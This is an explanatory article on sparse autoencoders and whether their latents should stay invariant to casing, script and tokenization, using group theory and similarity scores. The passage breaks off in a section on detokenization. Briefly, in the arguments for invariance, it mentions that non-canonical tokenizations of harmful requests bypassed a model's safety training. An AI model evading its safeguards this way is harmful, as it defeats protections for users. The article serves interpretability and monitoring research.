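# Should Sparse Dictionary Features Be Invariant to Surface Form, and How to Test It

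## Background: sparse autoencoders, tokens and surface form

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into many separate units called latents. They hope that each latent stands for something a person can name, such as dogs, French text or requests for medical advice. An SAE's latents together make up its dictionary. One meaning can have many written forms. "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and the typo "dgo" mean nearly the same to a reader, but the model receives them as different sequences of symbols, and they may activate different latents. If a latent labelled "dogs" is active on the first two and inactive on the others, it is unclear whether it tracks the animal or particular ways of writing the word.

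Surface form is the way content is written, including its casing, spelling, script, tokenization and word choice. Anyone who uses an SAE to inspect a model needs to know how much the SAE's latents depend on surface form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, gives the hypothetical case of an auditor who relies on a latent labelled "deception". If that latent responds mainly to English, less to Russian and even less to Serbian in Cyrillic, the auditor could miss deceptive text because of its alphabet.

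### Tokens

A separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-4's has about 100,000 entries), and gives the language model only their numbers, not their letters. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. As a result, common strings become single tokens and rare strings are split into several. "dog" and "Dog" are different strings, so they get different numbers, and nothing in the numbers shows that the two are related.

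How the cuts fall depends on the tokenizer. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, list the splits of one word for several model families:

| Written form | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| running | running | running | running |
| Running | Running | Running | Running |
| RUNNING | RUN / NING | RUNNING | R / UN / NING |
| RuNnInG | Ru / N / n / In / G | Ru / N / n / In / G | Ru / N / n / In / G |

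When Dillitzer and colleagues put whole inputs into capitals, the Qwen2.5 tokenizer produced 7.74% more tokens. Scrambled casing can increase the count more. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example in which the Gemma 2 tokenizer splits "This is a string, or is it?" into nine tokens and a version with erratic capitals into thirteen. The two sequences share only "a", "or", the comma and the question mark.

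Spaces and punctuation also affect tokenization. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so a word at the start of a line and the same word in mid-sentence can be separate vocabulary entries. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, count eleven entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary. The string "strawberry" has no entry of its own and is split into str / aw / berry. "Strawberry" is split into Str / aw / berry, so the capital changes only the first of the three tokens.

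A typo can be more disruptive than a capital letter. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of "doctor" and "doctro". Swapping two letters can split a familiar word into pieces that rarely appear together in the model's training data, and the effect is largest for tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens.

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, but *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) reports that the two versions of a text yield entirely different token sequences. Outside the Latin alphabet, a token may also be smaller than a letter. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note that their tokenizer splits the Arabic letter ث into two tokens, each a single byte.

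### Activations, directions and superposition

The model looks up each token number in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and is the usual input to an SAE. "dog" and "Dog" start from separate rows of the table, so any similarity between their vectors must come from training. A word split into several tokens has no starting vector of its own. Llama 3 splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", so the model has the whole word available only when it reaches "NING", and an SAE applied at the first token receives the activation for the word "RUN" instead.

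The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The idea comes largely from early word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is almost certainly false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support, from sentiment to the latitude of cities, but the result can depend on how researchers define the concept. In a small model of the board game Othello, linear probes (linear classifiers trained on labelled activations) were 62 to 75% accurate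 at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my stone" from "your stone". The definition could matter for words too. If a model has separate directions for "dog" and "DOG", a researcher who looks for a single dog direction is looking for the wrong object.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the phrase covers several distinct claims. SAEs rest on the additive one, in which an activation is a sum of concept directions. Here the model faces a shortage of room. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, and a language model deals with far more than a few thousand concepts. Superposition is the proposed way out: the network uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of these can grow exponentially with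 the dimension. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activation is

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $f_i$ its strength on the input. The price is interference. With directions of length one, projecting $h$ onto $w_j$ gives

$$\langle h, w_j\rangle = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \langle w_i, w_j\rangle,$$

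that is, the strength of concept $j$ plus a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it. This stays tolerable as long as the concepts are sparse, since a sentence about dogs is seldom also about tax law and Byzantine art, and most of the $f_i$ are zero. Toy networks do store concepts in this way, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) recounts. For large models the idea is still unproven, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, class it among the field's core hypotheses.

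### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the sum: given only the activation, it looks for a short list of directions and strengths that would produce it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard equations. From an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers, the encoder computes $m$ latent values, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

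$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$, so the decoder adds up a few directions, each scaled by its latent's value. The latents above zero on a given input are its active set. Training lowers the loss

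$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})),$$

in which the first term measures the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE will give up for a shorter list. The loss has no term for meaning. Whether "dog" and "DOG" end up with a shared latent depends on what helps to rebuild activations cheaply.

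Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The SAEs that Karne examined have 16,384 latents, of which about ten to twenty are active at a time.

SAEs differ mostly in the rule that decides which latents are active. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so any latent with a positive value is active. They also used an L1 penalty, $S = \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$, which is the sum of the latents' values. The penalty pushes every value down, so latents that add little to the reconstruction drop to zero, and the values of those that stay active tend to be too small.

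TopK SAEs do not use the sparsity penalty. In the version that *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes, the encoder keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance.

He and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty is the number of active latents, $\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change this number, so there is no useful gradient and training relies on an approximate one. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

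All of these rules apply a sharp cutoff to a continuous value, so a small difference in activation between two surface forms can change which latents are active. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2.0, and its value before the cutoff is 2.3 on "dog" and 1.9 on "DOG". The model's activations for the two words differ only slightly along that latent's encoder direction, but the latent is active on "dog" and inactive on "DOG". Under TopK, a latent can become inactive even if its own value is unchanged, because another latent, perhaps one for capital letters, now has a higher value. A difference between two active sets is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model treats the two words differently.

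Papers use the word "feature" in conflicting ways. Many use it for a latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves it for the concept the model operates on, and uses "latent" for the direction the SAE has learned. Peng and colleagues do nearly the opposite, using "feature" for the number and "concept" for the quality that a text may or may not have. Using "latent" for the learned unit and "concept" for the meaning avoids this conflict.

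### How latents get their labels

Sixteen thousand latents are too many to label by hand, so language models write the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program collects texts that activate the latent, usually including those that activate it most strongly. A language model reads them and writes a short description. A second model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new text. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score. Public directories such as Neuronpedia let anyone look up a latent's label.

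The words that most activate a latent can suggest whether it tracks meaning or spelling. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) presents a dictionary in which the top words for one latent include "mathematical", "Mathematical", "mathematics" and "math", so the latent seems to track a subject regardless of casing. The top words for another latent are "BAY", "bays", "Bays", "Bayesian" and "baie", which share letters but have no common meaning.

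Top examples are also selected by the latent's own firing, which limits what we can learn from them. Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, P(concept | active), from sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present, P(active | concept). Top examples bear on specificity, but measuring sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept and were chosen without looking at the latent.

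A latent can respond mostly to one kind of text and still miss some of that text. One latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Yet in a handful of random examples, it fails to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", five times, and another latent fires in exactly those places. Where the tokenizer splits a letter in two, the latent typically fires only on the last piece, and a third latent fires on the first. A labeller who saw only the top examples would write "Arabic script", which describes all of those examples correctly but leaves out these exceptions.

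Scoring the label on new text can fail to reveal that a latent misses a rare surface form. Suppose one in a hundred mentions of dogs is in capitals, and a latent misses exactly those. The label "dogs" then predicts the latent's activity correctly on 99 of 100 mentions, so the score barely drops. Karne found a case like this in Gemma 3 27B. Two language models had labelled a latent "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes and comebacks". It was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian with Latin letters, but inactive on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic.

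### Feature splitting and the two questions

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384 latents, the number of latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, went from one to three to many more. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. The training loss can cause a concept like "dog" to split by casing or spelling in the same way.

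Whether that is a defect depends on what the SAE is used for. Capitals can mark a name, an acronym or a raised voice, and Rabe and colleagues point out that the variants of "apple" need different tokens if the model is to distinguish them. An SAE whose latents reflect a distinction the model itself makes may simply be accurate. But a latent that misses "DOG" is of little use to someone who wants to detect mentions of dogs.

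Measuring how much latents depend on surface form requires texts that agree in meaning but differ in form, so we first have to decide what counts as form. It also requires a way to compare sets of active latents that doesn't count a concept as lost when a latent's value falls just below its threshold. Finally, it requires a precise definition of what it means for a latent to stay the same when the text changes, which the mathematical notion of invariance provides.

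## What invariance means: groups, orbits and equivalent texts

A program that swaps the case of every letter in a text turns "Dog" into "dOG", and running it again gives "Dog" back. Mathematicians call this kind of operation a symmetry.

### Groups, orbits and invariance

A group is a set of operations with a rule for combining them, which here means performing one after the other. Combining any two operations must give an operation in the set, one operation must change nothing, and every operation must have an inverse in the set that undoes it. The rule must also be associative, which performing operations in sequence always is. Let $s$ be case-swapping and $e$ be leaving the text alone. Since $s$ undoes itself, $ss = e$, and $\{e, s\}$ is a group with two elements.

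This group acts on texts, meaning that each member turns a text into a text, and combining members has the same effect as applying them in turn. The orbit of a text $x$ is the set of versions that the group can produce from it, $\{gx : g \in G\}$. The orbit of "dog" contains "dog" and "DOG", the orbit of "Dog" contains "Dog" and "dOG", and "1984" is alone in its orbit because it has no letters. To put "dog" and "Dog" in the same orbit, we need a larger group that can flip each letter separately. For a three-letter word, that group has $2^3 = 8$ members, and the orbit of "dog" contains all eight casings. So "invariant to casing" is an incomplete claim unless we specify which changes of casing we mean.

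Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, give the two standard definitions. For every $g$ in the group and every input $x$, a function $f$ is

$$\text{invariant if } f(gx) = f(x), \qquad \text{equivariant if } f(gx) = g f(x).$$

On the right-hand side of the second equation, $g$ acts on the output, so to define equivariance we must also say how the group acts on outputs. A function that counts the letters of a word is invariant to case-swapping. A function that marks capitals with 1 and small letters with 0 is equivariant, because swapping the case of the word flips every mark, as when "Dog" gives 100 and "dOG" gives 011. Invariance is the special case in which the group leaves every output unchanged.

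The choice between invariance and equivariance has a long history in machine vision. Much work on object recognition treated pose and lighting as nuisances to discard, while other researchers wanted to keep a record of them. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, think equivariance is more appropriate when a system learns without labels and will serve many tasks, since nobody knows in advance which transformations are nuisances. SAEs also learn without labels, and the same dictionary may serve one person looking for dogs and another looking for shouting.

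### Which surface changes form a group

Case-swapping is a clean example only for plain English letters. In the mailing-list post *Not x.islower() has different output than x.isupper() in list output*, Angelico (2016) swapped the case of the German letter ß twice in Python and got "ss". The capital form of ß is "SS", and nothing in those two letters shows that they came from a single one.

Serbian transliteration is also nearly invertible. Both alphabets have thirty letters, but the Latin one writes three of them (lj, nj and dž) with two characters each. Converting Cyrillic to Latin is mechanical, but to convert back, a program has to know that "nj" is one letter in "konj" (horse) and two in "injekcija" (injection). With a short list of such exceptions, switching scripts twice returns the original text, so the switch gives a second two-element group. *One Language, Two Scripts* builds its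 experiments on this operation.

Lower-casing can't belong to a group because it has no inverse. It sends "Dog", "DOG" and "dog" all to "dog", so the original can't be recovered. It still sorts texts into families that share a lower-case form. The documentation of the Haskell library *unicode-data-0.5.0* on Hackage defines two strings as a caseless match if and only if their case-folded forms agree, where case-folding is a version of lower-casing built for comparisons. Caseless matching is an equivalence relation: every text matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and if $x$ matches $y$ and $y$ matches $z$, then $x$ matches $z$. Any function $c$ that sends texts to a standard form defines an equivalence relation in the same way, with $x \sim x'$ when $c(x) = c(x')$.

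The segmentations of a string work the same way. If a tokenizer's vocabulary contains all the pieces, it can represent "dog" as dog, do / g, d / og or d / o / g. A string of $n$ characters has up to $2^{n-1}$ segmentations. No natural operation maps one segmentation to the next across all strings, but the string itself is an obvious standard form. Changing the segmentation is also the one surface change that clearly preserves meaning without further argument, because the reader sees the same text. However, a tokenizer normally produces only one of the segmentations, so the model may have seen the others rarely or never.

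Paraphrase is looser than all of these. "The film was good" is close in meaning to "the film was fairly good", which is close to "the film was fine", which is close to "the film was so-so", but few people would accept the first as a paraphrase of the last. Because the relation isn't transitive, it doesn't divide texts into non-overlapping sets, and a researcher has to decide how much a rewording may change the meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) writes $x \sim x'$ for texts that express the same content and uses no group. It measures how far the model's activation moves when a text is reworded and when its meaning is changed, then looks for directions that account for the movement due to meaning and respond little to rewording. The paper calls these directions "invariant" because they should stay the same across rewordings, even though the activation itself may shift.

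A reversible operation doesn't necessarily preserve meaning. Swapping two neighbouring letters and swapping case can both be undone by repeating them, but the first can turn "causal" into "casual" and the second turns "us" into "US". Proving that an operation belongs to a group therefore doesn't show that it preserves meaning.

Testing invariance requires only an equivalence relation, because the test is whether $f(x) = f(x')$ whenever $x \sim x'$, which doesn't involve inverses or a rule for combining transformations. Every group of transformations gives such a relation, in which two texts are equivalent if they are in the same orbit. The identity makes this relation reflexive, inverses make it symmetric, and combining transformations makes it transitive. Conversely, we can construct a group from any equivalence relation by taking all the permutations that keep each text within its equivalence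 class, but this group is so large and arbitrary that it adds nothing to the relation.

### Splitting two codes into a shared and a changing part

An SAE produces a list of latent values, called a code, for each token. Two versions of a text often have different numbers of tokens, so comparing them requires a single code $z$ for each text. *One Language, Two Scripts* uses the code at the final token, which gave more robust results than averaging over tokens.

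Suppose a text has code $z$ and its case-swapped version has code $z'$. Define

$$u = \frac{z + z'}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{z - z'}{2}.$$

Then $z = u + v$ and $z' = u - v$. The part $u$ is the same for both texts, and $v$ changes sign when we go from one to the other. Expanding the squares gives

$$|u|^2 + |v|^2 = \frac{|z|^2 + |z'|^2}{2}, \qquad |u|^2 - |v|^2 = z \cdot z'.$$

A natural score is the difference between the two parts as a fraction of their total:

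$$S = \frac{|u|^2 - |v|^2}{|u|^2 + |v|^2} = \frac{2\, z \cdot z'}{|z|^2 + |z'|^2}.$$

If the codes are identical, $v = 0$ and $S = 1$. The usual SAE cutoffs leave no negative values, so $z \cdot z'$ is a sum of nonnegative terms. It is zero, giving $S = 0$, only when no latent is active on both texts. In that case $u$ is still nonzero and is as large as $v$, because averaging two codes that share no active latents leaves half of each.

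Here is a small invented case with four latents.

| Latent | $z$, "dog" | $z'$, "DOG" | $u$ | $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dogs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| pets | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| small letters | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| capitals | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The product $z \cdot z'$ is 9, and the squared lengths of the codes are 14 and 13, so $S = 18/27 \approx 0.67$. In the split, $|u|^2 = 11.25$ and $|v|^2 = 2.25$, which also gives $S = 9/13.5 \approx 0.67$.

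Many studies compare only the active sets. If we replace every positive value by 1, $S$ becomes the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared latents divided by the sum of the sizes of the two sets. In the example this is $2/5 = 0.4$. The Jaccard similarity, which *One Language, Two Scripts* uses, divides the number of shared latents by the number active on at least one of the texts, and gives $1/4 = 0.25$. For active sets, either score can be computed from the other, since $S = 2J/(1+J)$, but a Dice score in one paper is not directly comparable with a Jaccard score in another. The graded score is higher than both here because it weights latents by their strength, so the strong "dogs" latent affects it much more than the loss of the weak "pets" latent.

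With strength-weighting, one strong latent that is active on nearly all text can keep the score high even if the other latents change, so the score needs to be compared with those of unrelated texts. Strength-weighting also only partly solves the problem of cutoffs, since a latent still drops to zero in the code when its value falls just below its threshold. Comparing the values before the cutoff would avoid this, preferably using only latents that are active on at least one of the texts, so that thousands of inactive ones don't dominate the result. Those values can be negative, so the score could then fall as low as −1.

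Unlike cosine similarity, $S$ is lower when two codes differ in overall strength. If $z' = 2z$, the same latents are active at twice the strength, so the cosine is 1 but $S$ is 0.8. For orbits with more than two members, such as the eight casings of "dog", the shared part is the average code of the orbit and the changing part is the deviations from that average.

### When a group acts on activations in a regular way

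So far the group has done no work that a list of matched pairs couldn't do. It becomes useful when the same surface change moves the model's activations in the same way for every text. Erdogan and Lucic make this assumption precise. They write $\psi(x)$ for the activation on input $x$ and suppose that for each $g$ there is a matrix $\rho(g)$, the same for all inputs, with $\psi(gx) \approx \rho(g)\psi(x)$. The linear representation hypothesis makes the activation a sum of concept directions $D_i$ with strengths $z(x)_i$. Putting the two together gives their extended hypothesis:

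$$\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\sum_i z(x)_i D_i = \sum_i z(x)_i\, \big(\rho(g) D_i\big).$$

The strengths stay fixed and the matrix moves the directions. An ordinary SAE has no such matrix, so if a model represents an upright cup and a cup on its side along different directions, the SAE needs a separate latent for each orientation. With four orientations, the dictionary may need four times as many latents.

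Their evidence comes from images. They fitted a matrix to predict how activations change when an image rotates by multiples of 90 degrees, and compared it with the assumption that the activations don't change. The numbers below are shares of variance explained ($R^2$). The last column, calculated from them, is the share of the remaining variance that the fitted matrix accounts for.

| Model and images | No change assumed | Fitted matrix | Share of the remainder |
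| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| ZooBot, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| DinoBloom, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The assumption holds almost perfectly for the small network. For the larger pretrained models, the high $R^2$ is weaker evidence, because the activations barely changed and one matrix explains between a third and two thirds of the change. The experiment also tests only whether a matrix satisfies $\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\psi(x)$. If one does, the rest of the equation follows, because a matrix can always act on a sum term by term. The claim that $D_i$ and $\rho(g)D_i$ are the same concept in two orientations is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment doesn't test it.

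Erdogan and Lucic did not test text, but their framework separates two ways a language model might handle capitals. In both, applying $\rho(s)$, the matrix for case-swapping, twice must give back the original activation. The model might have one direction for dogs and another, at right angles to it, for casing, with positive values for lowercase and negative values for capitals. Then $\rho(s)$ is a reflection that reverses the casing direction and leaves the dog direction unchanged. An SAE can represent a thousand words in both casings with about 1,002 latents, one for each word and two for casing, because latent values can't be negative. Alternatively, the model might have separate directions for "dog" and "DOG" which $\rho(s)$ exchanges, and an accurate SAE would then need 2,000 latents. A single matrix predicts the effect of capitals in both models, but only the first gives a dictionary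 with a case-free latent for dogs.

Higgins and colleagues had earlier used groups to say what it means for a representation to keep different kinds of change apart, which the field calls disentanglement. Their example is a small grid world containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically and change colour. Stepping off one edge brings the object back at the opposite edge, and colours also run in a circle, so every move has an inverse. The group of all changes is a direct product, $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, meaning that the three kinds of change combine freely and in any order. A representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if

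1. the group acts on the representation space $Z$,
2. the map $f$ from states of the world to representations is equivariant, so that $g \cdot f(w) = f(g \cdot w)$,
3. $Z$ splits into parts $Z_x$, $Z_y$ and $Z_c$, each affected by its own subgroup and left fixed by the others.

If the group also acts on each part by matrices, they call the representation linearly disentangled. Take a grid with $N$ positions each way and $N$ colours, and let $\omega = e^{2\pi i/N}$, the complex number that makes one $N$th of a full turn when we multiply by it. A map that satisfies the definition is then

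$$f(x, y, c) = (\omega^x,\; \omega^y,\; \omega^c).$$

A step to the right multiplies the first number by $\omega$, which rotates it by $1/N$ of a full circle, and leaves the other two unchanged. After $N$ steps, the first number returns to its starting value. When Higgins and colleagues trained an existing type of autoencoder on pictures of the grid world, it nearly separated the three kinds of change, but it represented positions along lines instead of circles.

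Similarly, in Serbian text, swapping case and switching between Latin and Cyrillic script give the same result in either order (apart from awkward capitals in two-character letters such as "Nj"), so together they generate a group of four operations. A disentangled representation would have one part that changes with case and another that changes with script, and could have a third that neither affects, which might encode the meaning. For some other pairs of surface changes, the order matters. Capitalizing the first letter of "dog" and then exchanging the first two letters gives "oDg", while the reverse order gives "Odg". Such operations can't be separate factors of a direct product, so the definition rules out a separate part for each. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about rotating an object around different axes in three dimensions.

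Two features of the definition limit what we can learn from it about SAEs. First, it depends on a decomposition that someone has to supply. A representation that mixes horizontal and vertical position is entangled if we treat them as separate factors and disentangled if we treat position as one. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover useful decompositions by acting on the world and observing what stays the same, and *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary. This is less of an obstacle with text, because a researcher can write both versions of a text. Second, the parts of $Z$ can have any number of dimensions and needn't line up with its axes. An SAE's latents are axes, so a code can be perfectly disentangled in this sense even if every latent mixes casing and meaning.

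### Invariance scores for explanations

A person who reads the active latents of an SAE is using them as an explanation of what the model is doing. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, ask how explanations in general should behave when an input changes in a way that makes no difference to the model. A heat map over an image should move with the image, so it should be equivariant. A list of the concepts present should be invariant, because a symmetry leaves the information in the input untouched and gives no concept a reason to appear or vanish. For an explanation $e$ they define

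$$\text{Inv}_G(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{sim}\big(e(gx),\, e(x)\big),$$

where sim is a measure of similarity. The equivariance score compares $e(gx)$ with the transformed explanation $g\,e(x)$ instead. They use cosine similarity for explanations made of real numbers and, for categories, the share of entries that agree.

Both choices need adjusting for SAE codes. The sum includes the operation that changes nothing, for which the similarity is always 1, so with a two-element group, two codes with no latent in common still score 0.5. The share of agreeing entries is worse. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, two active sets of twenty latents each with no overlap disagree on 40 entries and agree on the other 99.8%, all of which are latents that are inactive on both texts. Dice, Jaccard and the score $S$ avoid this because they don't count latents that are inactive on both texts.

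Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that any explanation becomes invariant if we average it over the group:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} e(gx).$$

Starting from another member of the orbit only rearranges the terms of the sum. For case-swapping and an SAE code, this average is exactly the shared part $u$. Large groups make the full sum impractical. A sentence with a hundred letters has about $10^{30}$ casings, and the paper handles groups of this size by sampling, with 50 samples for some of its scores. In tests on heart recordings and pictures of clothing, the invariance of concept explanations rose steadily with the number of samples and became perfect when the samples covered the whole group. Where there is no group, as with lower-casing, a simpler way to get invariance is to convert every text to the standard form before computing the code. However, this removes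 the casing before the text reaches the model, so the code describes the model's activity on the converted text rather than the original.

Their method assumes that the model being explained is itself invariant, and they warn that forcing an explanation to be invariant makes sense only in that case. The classifiers in their main experiments are invariant by design. The only one that takes text as input treats a review as an unordered bag of words, so shuffling the words can't affect it. Concept explanations were invariant when they used layers with invariant activations, but could fail to be invariant on other layers even though the model's final output never changed. Language models have no built-in invariance to casing or script, so a low score for an SAE may mean either that the dictionary introduced a distinction or that the model had already made it. Scoring the codes alone can't separate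 these cases, but also scoring the underlying activations on the same pairs of texts helps. Identical activations must produce identical codes, but a latent can still be invariant when the activations differ, if its encoder doesn't respond to the difference.

### Latents, active sets and readouts

The statement "SAE features are invariant to surface form" can mean at least three things. It can mean that each latent has the same value on equivalent texts $x$ and $x'$, so $z_i(x) = z_i(x')$ for every $i$. It can mean that the same latents are active on both texts, even if their values differ. Or it can mean that some readout $r$, a quantity we compute from the latents, satisfies $r(z(x)) = r(z(x'))$. The readout might be the sum of two latents, the larger of the two, or the output of a linear probe.

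If every latent is invariant, so are the active set and every readout. But an invariant active set or a single invariant readout does not imply that the latents are invariant. Suppose one latent has the value 3 on "dog" and 0 on "DOG", and another has these values reversed. Neither latent is invariant, the active sets do not overlap and $S = 0$, but the sum of the two latents is 3 in both cases. A dictionary can therefore fail the strictest test completely and still contain everything needed to detect dogs in either casing.

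*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* has a similar example. Its dictionary pairs general latents with narrower ones, and one general latent has "script" as its top word while a narrower latent beneath it has "Script". The top words don't show whether the general latent is also active on "Script". If it is, the general latent may be invariant to capitalization, and the narrower one may only mark the capital. If it isn't, recognizing the word in both forms requires a readout that combines the two latents.

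A particular latent can also fail to be invariant even when the active sets overlap heavily. If two versions of a text each activate twenty latents and share nineteen, the Jaccard similarity is $19/21 \approx 0.90$, but the latent that dropped out could be the only one of interest. *One Language, Two Scripts* measures overlap between active sets and leaves identifying the most script-invariant latents to future work.

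Invariance alone is also too easy to achieve. A latent that is never active is perfectly invariant, and so is a readout that always returns 7. Higgins and colleagues describe an earlier theory of vision, by Anselmi and colleagues, that avoids this by requiring both a single description for all versions of an object and clearly different descriptions for different objects. Similarly for text, a readout that gives 3 for "dog" and "DOG" is a dog detector only if it gives something else for "cat" and "CAT".

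A readout also depends on the examples used to choose it. With the two latents above, fitting a probe only on lowercase text would not push it to put weight on the latent for "DOG", because that latent is zero throughout the training data. The invariant readout exists in the dictionary, but finding it takes examples in both casings.

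## Should a dictionary discard surface form that the model keeps?

A probe that combines a latent for "dog" with a latent for "DOG" can detect dogs in either casing, but only someone who knows that both latents exist will think to build it. A single latent covering both forms would be more useful to anyone who browses a dictionary or sets an alarm on one latent. Whether an SAE should provide that latent depends partly on how the language model itself handles casing, spelling and script.

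### Arguments for invariance

The main argument for discarding surface form is reliability. Someone using a latent labelled "deception" wants it to be active on deceptive text in any casing or alphabet. Writers may also choose the form of their text deliberately. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) cites work by Geh and colleagues in which unusual tokenizations of harmful English requests got past a model's safety training, although the text was unchanged. A latent that depends on tokenization could fail to detect exactly the inputs that someone has designed to cause harm.

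Duplicate latents also take up space in the dictionary. Separate latents for two casings double the number needed for the same words, and separating two scripts and the presence or absence of a leading space as well brings the total to eight times as many. Space is not always scarce, since about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* also found that rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries before they get their own latent. Each version of a concept is rarer than the concept as a whole, so the least common versions may get no latent.

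Finally, duplicates split the evidence of an effect among several latents. If a researcher averages each latent's effect across a thousand texts, eight latents that are each active on an eighth of the texts will each show about an eighth of the effect. All eight might fall below the researcher's cutoff for importance.

### Arguments against invariance

Casing can change meaning. "US" is a country and "us" is a pronoun, and "Polish" and "polish" are unrelated words. A latent that ignored casing everywhere would have to merge these meanings. However, an SAE works on activations, which also reflect the preceding words. In "the American troops joined the us army", the context makes the country clear, so a latent for the United States could be active there and inactive on "join us". It is therefore reasonable to demand invariance across texts that mean the same thing in context, but not across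 all strings that match in lower case.

The model also needs surface form to produce its output. In a text written entirely in capitals, it has to give "DOG" a higher probability than "dog", so its activations must carry the casing through to the last layer. If an SAE's reconstruction of an activation leaves out the casing, running the model on that reconstruction could produce the right words in the wrong casing.

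The most serious objection is that an invariant dictionary can be unfaithful to the model. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when it is tokenized in the usual way but complies when it is tokenized unusually. A latent for harmful requests that is active both times is useful for detecting them. But a researcher who wants to know why the model complied needs to find what differed between the two runs, and a dictionary that ignores tokenization would hide that difference. How much this matters depends on how often models treat two forms of the same text differently.

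### How models assemble words from tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word, the model has to put the pieces back together, a process called detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied it by artificially splitting 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the activation at the split word's last piece and the activation for the intact word. Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour well. In the fifth of cases with the highest canonicity, the split and intact words led to the same top next-token prediction 78% of the time, against 24% in the lowest fifth.

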